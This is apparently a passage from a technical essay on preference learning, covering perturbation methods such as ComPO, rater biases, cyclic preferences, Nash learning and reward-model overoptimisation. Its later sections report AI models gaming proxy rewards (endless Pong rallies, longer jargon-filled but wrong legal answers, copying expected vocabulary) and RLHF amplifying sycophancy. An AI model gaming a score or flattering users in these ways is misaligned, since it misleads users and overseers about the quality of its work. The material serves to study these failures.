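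| Simulated panel | Perturb all | Perturb 20 | Reward model with PPO | Online DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Bradley-Terry raters | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.71 | −4.13 |
| 1,000 Weibull raters | 2.13 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.69 | −4.25 |
| 100 Weibull raters | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.63 | 1.69 | −4.22 |

The smaller panel did about as well as the larger one, although the theorem requires a panel size on the order of H², which is 400 here. This is some evidence that the bound is pessimistic. However, training was less steady than with the other methods, and fewer raters made it even less steady. Zhang and Ying suspect that a KL penalty would help. Calculating it requires only the policies' probabilities, so people wouldn't have to give more answers.

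DPO's poor result is weak evidence about how it performs on language models. Its derivation assumes that each action has one certain result, which is true when a model adds a token to a text but not when a move can randomly go backwards. Zhang and Ying also note that DPO had to stay close to a poor reference policy.

The lead over PPO is small. The margins of error, about 0.09 for each score, come from repeated evaluations of the policies, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained them. PPO's reward model also learned only from runs of an untrained policy, a limitation that did serious damage in the 2017 Pong experiment. It probably mattered less on a grid this small, where even random movement reaches many squares.

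The bigger limitation is the number of answers. The perturbation method used a billion, from 1,000 updates with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 raters per pair. At 4 seconds per answer, real people would need more than a million hours. The reward model had half a billion answers to learn from, for rewards on 25 squares. The experiment shows that the perturbation method can work when answers are plentiful, but it doesn't show how the method compares with a reward model when answers are scarce.

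### Letting stored answers judge the copies

Comparing perturbed models takes much less human effort if nobody has to look at them. In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a stored set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They perturb the language model and calculate the probability that the perturbed copy gives to each stored answer. The copy passes if the chosen answer has become more likely and the rejected one less likely, and fails otherwise.

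This test is stricter than the DPO loss. In the earlier example, the loss improved even though the chosen answer's probability fell from 20% to 10%. A copy with those probabilities would fail ComPO's test.

For each stored pair, the computer tries 1,600 or 1,800 perturbations, adds up the ones that pass, subtracts the ones that fail, and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. One preference label therefore determines the result of at least 1,600 comparisons between parameter settings, and the 100 labels in the main experiments determined at least 160,000. The labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that its creators describe as AI feedback, so the experiments did not test human preferences.

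The direction has a simple form when the perturbations are small. Let a be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, and b the gradient of the rejected answer's. On average, ComPO moves the parameters in the direction

a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. DPO moves them along a − b, without dividing by the lengths.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 1). DPO's direction, (−1, −1), lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, which is an example of likelihood displacement. ComPO's direction, about (0.11, −0.45), raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.11 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.24. For small enough steps, ComPO's average direction never lowers the chosen answer's probability or raises the rejected one's.

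One could also calculate this direction from two ordinary gradients. The perturbations save memory but provide no additional information about the slope.

The share of perturbations that pass depends on the angle between a and b. It is 50% if they point in opposite directions, 25% if they are perpendicular, and about 7% in the example, where they are 27 degrees apart. ComPO skips a pair if 20% or fewer pass, which for small perturbations means an angle of 72 degrees or less, so it would skip the example. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 extension of ComPO, the average number of passes for the first ten pairs ranged from 242 to 591. Three pairs fell below 320, the cutoff for the usual 1,600 perturbations. Part of ComPO's protection against displacement may therefore come from skipping the pairs most likely to cause it, much as Razin and colleagues recommended.

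### A guarantee with a difficult assumption

ComPO also provably reaches a point where the gradient is small. Like Cai and colleagues' method, it assumes that the gradient is concentrated in a few parameters, so the number of comparisons it needs hardly depends on d.

The proof also assumes that a smooth function measures how good each version of the model is, and that one version has a lower value than another exactly when it passes the test against it. That can't be true of a model that can reach all three of these versions:

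| Version | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 5% |

C passes against A, so C must have a lower value than A. But neither A nor B passes against the other, and neither do B and C, so all three values must also be equal, which is a contradiction. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealised test, and the evidence for ComPO comes from its experiments.

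The version that Chen and colleagues used in practice also differs from the one in the proof. They perturbed only the output layer, the last part of the network, which converts its internal vector into a score for each token. In Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this layer has about 0.13 billion. They then set the smallest entries of each update to zero and kept about 1%. According to the 2026 extension, this changed about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model. (The 2025 paper gives 0.0002%, apparently the same figure before conversion to a percentage.)

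### What ComPO gained

Chen and colleagues first set aside the pairs in which the original model gave both answers similar probabilities. They call these pairs noisy, although the labels aren't necessarily wrong. They trained each model with DPO on the remaining pairs, then ran ComPO on 100 of the noisy ones. The table shows win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own.

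| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | The same, then ComPO (best of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Reporting the best of five runs makes the gains look larger. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the 2026 extension gives an average of 25.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the typical gain over DPO is about 0.9 points, not the 2 points from the best run.

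Results on other tests were uneven. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, Mistral-7B Instruct rose from 5.86 to 7.69, while the other three models changed by about 0.2 or less. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length, the same Mistral model fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Its average answer length had also fallen, from 513 to 468, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge favoured longer answers. When they later used more perturbations and GPT-4.1 as the judge, ComPO scored slightly higher than DPO.

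ComPO also improved models already trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, three such models gained between 0.8 and 2.1 points.

To check for likelihood displacement, the team measured the probabilities of one noisy pair before and after training. In one run with Llama-3-8B Instruct, the chosen answer became about 3% more likely and the rejected one about 10% less likely. In three runs with this model and three with Gemma-2-9B, the probabilities moved in the intended direction or stayed the same. Results for Mistral-7B were mixed. The check used a pair from training, so it doesn't show where the rest of the probability went. UltraFeedback also mainly covers helpfulness, whereas the most worrying displacement Razin and colleagues found was in refusals of unsafe requests.

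### What the 2026 extension added

Chen and colleagues tested variations of the design on Mistral-7B Instruct, running each setting five times. Increasing the number of perturbations per pair from 800 to 5,400 raised the average AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.7% to 26.5%. Perturbing parts of two more layers raised it from 25.0% to 26.0%.

Setting the update's small entries to zero mattered more. When the team kept every entry, the average was 23.4%, slightly below the score before ComPO. Keeping 1% to 6% of them gave about 26%. With so few perturbations for 0.13 billion parameters, most of an update is random sideways movement, and zeroing the small entries removes much of it.

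The computation required is moderate. On 30 GPUs, 600 perturbations of Mistral's output layer took 50 seconds, so 160,000 would take about 3.7 hours at that rate. Llama-3-8B needed about 23 gigabytes of memory per GPU, compared with 77 for DPO, though the two measurements come from different hardware.

The main addition in 2026 was an online version. The stored pairs still determine the direction of each update, but the model also writes new answers to a set of prompts. Nobody labels these answers. The computer uses them to estimate how far the model has drifted from the reference model, then divides the step size by

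1 + ρ × (drift above the threshold),

where ρ controls the strength of the correction. If ρ is 10 and the drift is 0.1 above the threshold, the step is half as long. A further option, replay, sometimes returns to stored pairs for which enough perturbations had recently passed, and tries new perturbations on them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on three newer models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The scores are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

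| Model | DPO | With ComPO | With drift control | With drift control and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

They also prove that an idealised online version stays within a set distance of the reference model, because it rejects any update that would take it further. The practical version only shortens its steps, so the proof doesn't cover it. The scores improve at every stage for all three models, but the table has no margins of error. If these models vary as much between runs as Mistral did, individual gains of half a point or less could be due to chance.

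## Where does the analogy break down?

The same pair formula applies to two answers and to two sets of parameters, but it doesn't show how many trials a method needs, which errors cancel, or whether all the verdicts reflect the same goal. People comparing answers and a computer comparing losses differ considerably in these respects.

### Varying outputs or varying parameters

When people compare two answers from one model, the parameters stay fixed and only the answers vary. The verdict shows which answer should become more likely. A computer can separately work out how to change the parameters by calculating ∇log π(y), the effect of each parameter on the answer's log-probability. When a computer compares two perturbed copies of the model by loss, all the parameters vary at once, and a single verdict has to guide every change.

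Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying each of three inputs (2, 0 and 1) by its own parameter and adding the results. If a trial shows that a slightly higher prediction would be better, we can calculate from the model's formula that the first parameter should rise twice as much as the third, and that the second should stay the same because its input is zero. Perturbing the parameters instead would change all three in random proportions, and the useless changes would cancel out only over many trials.

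In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) proved upper bounds on the number of trials needed to bring the average excess loss down to ε. For predictions of this kind with b inputs, a method that varies the prediction needs at most about 1/ε⁴ trials, however many inputs there are. The upper bound for varying the parameters is about b²/ε⁴, which is a million times larger with 1,000 inputs.

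The advantage can reverse when an agent takes many actions in a row. If a run lasts H timesteps and each action consists of p numbers, the limits for bringing the squared gradient down to ε are proportional to

d²/ε³ when varying the d parameters, and p²H⁴/ε⁴ when varying the actions.

The action method that Vemula and colleagues analysed changes one randomly chosen timestep per run and multiplies the result by H, which also multiplies the noise. Perturbing the parameters changes the agent's behaviour throughout the run, and the total reward is a single measurement however long the run lasts. (The proof assumes that the total stays within fixed limits.)

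Their experiments fit this pattern. In one, a network with 21,840 parameters had to recognise handwritten digits and was told only whether each guess was right. Varying the guesses worked better than varying the parameters. Two others used simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, with simple policies of 16 and 102 parameters. Varying the actions worked better in short runs, but varying the parameters worked much better in long ones, which went up to 200 timesteps. Varying outputs therefore works better for large models on short tasks, while varying parameters works better for small models on long tasks.

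Qiu and colleagues' 30-copy method outperformed policy gradients on Countdown, even though this reasoning suggests that perturbing parameters should not work for language models. With 7 billion parameters, d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹, while H⁴ for a 500-token answer is about 6 × 10¹⁰. Qiu and colleagues cite the analysis as one reason researchers expected evolution strategies to fail at this scale. The theory doesn't rule out their result because, like Zhang and Ying's theorem, it gives only upper limits and doesn't account for any special structure in the reward.

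Perturbing every parameter also moves the model in directions that are irrelevant to the reward. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, each unit of movement towards a higher reward comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO left about 88% of a model's parameters almost unchanged, while evolution strategies left only 2% to 4% almost unchanged. The extra movement also affected other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. Over three runs, the average drift on other tasks was 53% of the drift on the trained task with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO, although the evolution strategies figure varied widely between runs.

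Methods that use only two copies have had more trouble. Behric, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConMeZO*, attribute the slow progress of one such method, MeZO, to the number of dimensions. They made it up to twice as fast by drawing perturbations from a cone around the direction of recent updates. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted MeZO to tasks with automatically checked answers, and in some settings the model's final accuracy was zero. In two of these, accuracy had been above zero after the first pass through the data. Weak rewards and a poorly chosen learning rate may have contributed, so these results don't show that every two-point method would fail.

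A method can also vary the parameters and still assign credit through the outputs. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), each perturbed copy of the model writes one answer, and the copies' majority vote determines the rewards. The perturbations make the answers vary, and an ordinary gradient step then makes the better answers more likely, so there is no need to infer from the rewards how each parameter should change.

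### Counting wins or averaging values

Comparing two parameter settings by loss usually means averaging each setting's loss over the data and then choosing the one with the lower average. People usually choose case by case, and a developer or a training algorithm then combines their choices. Choosing before combining the cases, rather than after, can change the winner.

Suppose model A's answers are worth 1 on 60% of prompts and −10 on the other 40%, while model B's are always worth 0. A person who never makes a mistake would prefer A on 60% of prompts, but A's average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so B is better on average. A computer that compared average losses would choose B, but one that counted the prompts on which each model had the lower loss would choose A. Counting wins can therefore favor the model that is worse on average even without a human judge.

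Zhang and Ying's method avoids the problem by converting each pair's vote share into a gap in value before averaging. A reward model can do something similar if raters' random errors indicate the size of the gap on each prompt. This becomes much harder when raters disagree because they want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant has a value of −1 for 80% of users and +20 for the other 20%. The average value is then +3.2, but responses that mention the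 grant lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

Human comparisons often have hidden context, meaning factors that affect raters' choices but that the model doesn't see. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such comparisons provably ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, if raters compare all pairs equally often. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. It gives the same order as average value when disagreement affects every option in the same way, as with independent random errors of equal size. In general, though, no algorithm can recover the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

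The researchers also tested a practical case, using a dataset from Anthropic. Some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the data given to a reward model doesn't include which instruction a rater followed. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

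| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, estimating a range of values and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates the range of opinions about an answer and scores the answer using a pessimistic value from that range. An answer that is very helpful by one standard but very harmful by the other therefore gets a low score.

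Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value comparisons can lose in the worst case. They assume that every user values each option between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model. A constant k, which multiplies the difference in value, determines how reliably users choose the option they value more. If each user makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best achievable average value is at least

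(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

times what the method achieves. With k = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, and the formula gives about 2.5. So no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average, even with unlimited users.

Average value isn't the only reasonable aim. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the win rate is the only measure of a model that rests on preference data alone, since any other measure needs an extra assumption such as the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the strongest feelings could be dangerous if a small group has extreme preferences. But a developer who cares about rare disasters has a good reason to prefer average value, because four very bad answers in ten matter more than six slightly better ones.

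### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Random errors shrink when more people judge the same pair, just as errors in a measured loss shrink with more data. A bias that the raters share doesn't shrink, and repetition can make its effect worse.

Suppose answer B is really half a point better than answer A, but A is longer, and every rater gives the longer answer an extra point. Each rater's judgement of the difference also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single rater then prefers the worse answer 60% of the time. Averaging the judgements of 100 raters reduces the standard deviation of this error to 0.2 points, and the panel prefers the worse answer 99% of the time.

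Broukhim and colleagues measured two such biases in their experiment with text and synthetic speech. Raters gave longer answers higher scores, and the effect was stronger for text. They also scored the second answer they saw about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Researchers can cancel the effect of order by showing each answer first half the time. Length is harder to correct for because it is part of the answer, and a longer answer is sometimes better.

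The same experiment shows that even a reliable average can depend on something other than an answer's content. With about nine raters per answer, people who read the answers and people who heard the same words favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

Flattery is the best-known shared bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's data in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that raters caused the problem.

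More recent evidence suggests a weaker and less uniform bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always encourage flattery, but it can on some subjects and under some rating procedures.

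Training can turn a slight bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.2. If a model starts out flattering in 10% of its answers and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, so the model flatters in 45% of its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification for answers that endorse a user's false belief.

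Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, so their agreement can look like a sign of quality. A confident mistake that takes expert knowledge to spot can likewise mislead nine lay raters as easily as one. Lambert adds that an answer's opening words can disproportionately influence the choice, and that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct in training than flattery.

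### Preferences that run in a circle

Every parameter setting has an average loss on a fixed dataset, so if setting A has a lower loss than B, and B has a lower loss than C, then A has a lower loss than C. Human preferences don't have to follow this rule, even if every individual is consistent.

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
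|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three equal-sized groups of people, two might prefer answer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. A procedure that always keeps the majority's choice could then go from A to C to B and back to A. Each new choice would win two thirds of the votes, but the procedure would make no progress. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives all three answers the same value and predicts an even split for every pair.

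Three policies can beat one another in a circle even if everyone agrees on the exact value of every answer. Suppose the first policy's answers are worth 2, 4 or 9, the second's 1, 6 or 8, and the third's 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability for each value. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five comparisons out of nine. All three have an average value of 5, so a computer comparing averages would rank them equally.

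For such cases, Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* proposes the minimax equilibrium, a mixture of options that no rival beats on average. He considers it the only solution that could be sensible, but warns that this doesn't make it sensible. He is content with it for most purposes because nothing reliably outperforms any option in the mixture. For any option x in the mixture and any rival y, x does better than y against some third option. In the table, C beats A, but A does better than C against B.

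Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the same idea into a training method for language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. The goal is the policy

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)],

which is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent. During training, the current model writes one answer and an opponent writes the other. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. The predicted chance of winning then serves as the reward.

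The Nash policy differs from a policy trained on a reward model when the groups are almost equal. If group 1 is 36% of people and the others are 32% each, a reward model gives A the highest value, and without a KL penalty the trained policy always answers A, even though 64% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy answers A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the mixture better reflects a divided population. The mixture also changes gradually as group sizes change, whereas the reward model's top choice can switch completely.

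The idea appeared earlier in voting theory. Gölz and colleagues identify it with a voting rule called maximal lotteries and show that it achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value. Training against a reward model has a guarantee at best about half as good when the policy can move any distance from its starting point. If that distance is limited, the worst case can get exponentially worse as k grows.

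Even the best guarantee can leave most of the value unachieved, because the game still doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the only options are the two models from the earlier example, with average values of −3.4 and 0, the equilibrium always picks the worse one because it wins 60% of comparisons. Mixing also gives some people the answer they like least. In the three-group example, group 1 would get C 36% of the time.

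Training may also have difficulty reaching the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple method in which the model competes with itself converges, but finds that it may be unstable and proposes a stabilised version.

How much this matters depends on how common circles are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work rules them out by assuming a link function. Some measurements exist for AI models, which now supply many comparisons. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found that circles were rarer in more capable models on one set of questions. The trend weakened when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position.

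A circle may also mean that the data combine several consistent points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues this about the choices of a single language model and recovers the separate rankings from the combined data. If human data are similar, identifying a user's group would help more than finding a compromise between the groups. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead separates the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking from the part that runs in a circle.

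### Training against a stand-in

When a computer compares two losses, it measures the quantity that training is meant to reduce. But a reward model only estimates what people prefer, so training a policy against it favours answers that it overrates. In an early case from 2017, agents trained this way to play Pong learned to keep rallies going forever.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the process with three answers. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model initially gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward model correctly ranks the first answer above the second but gives the rare third answer the highest reward. If the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the best policies under the KL-penalised objective are as follows.

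| KL penalty | Share of the overrated answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training improves the answers because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Stronger training raises the reward further but makes the answers worse than they were before training. A test on the original answers would have given little warning, since the overrated answer made up only 2% of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general difficulty that training changes the answers and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

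Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers, the gain in true reward followed

gain = c₁√KL − c₂KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting model and the constants depend on the size of the reward model. This curve peaks where √KL = c₁/(2c₂), and the whole gain has disappeared by the time KL is four times as large as at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gain followed √KL × (c₁ − c₂ log √KL), with different constants. That curve also rises and then falls, but the gain disappears only when KL is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "true" reward in these experiments came from another fixed reward model standing in for people, so the formulas may not carry over exactly to human judgement.

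Newer experiments show the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rewards from written grading rubrics. On medical questions, the score on a separate test rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the separate test score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in legal reasoning. On 320 test questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Yet the answers looked more professional because they were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

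Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO shows the same rise and fall, sometimes within the first pass through the data. Collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that the benefit shrinks with each round.

Decline isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring of many samples does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour answers that training can make more common. A policy that stays close to its starting point may never produce enough such answers to do much damage.

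A training loss is also a stand-in for what its designers want, which they often can't write down. A model can do well on its training data and badly elsewhere, and even a reward that a program measures exactly can lead to useless behaviour. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, the policy gradient method sometimes produced meaningless symbols, although there was no reward model to exploit.

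Exploiting a score doesn't require gradients either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a search that mutated the instructions given to a model and scored the results. One mutation made the model copy the expected vocabulary, which raised the score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

Reward models and fixed losses are both stand-ins, but they fail differently. A reward model can be accurate on familiar answers and wrong on new ones, so fresh human comparisons can expose and correct its errors. A fixed loss is calculated the same way everywhere. If it measures the wrong thing, comparing more copies of the model on more data will only find the wrong optimum more reliably.
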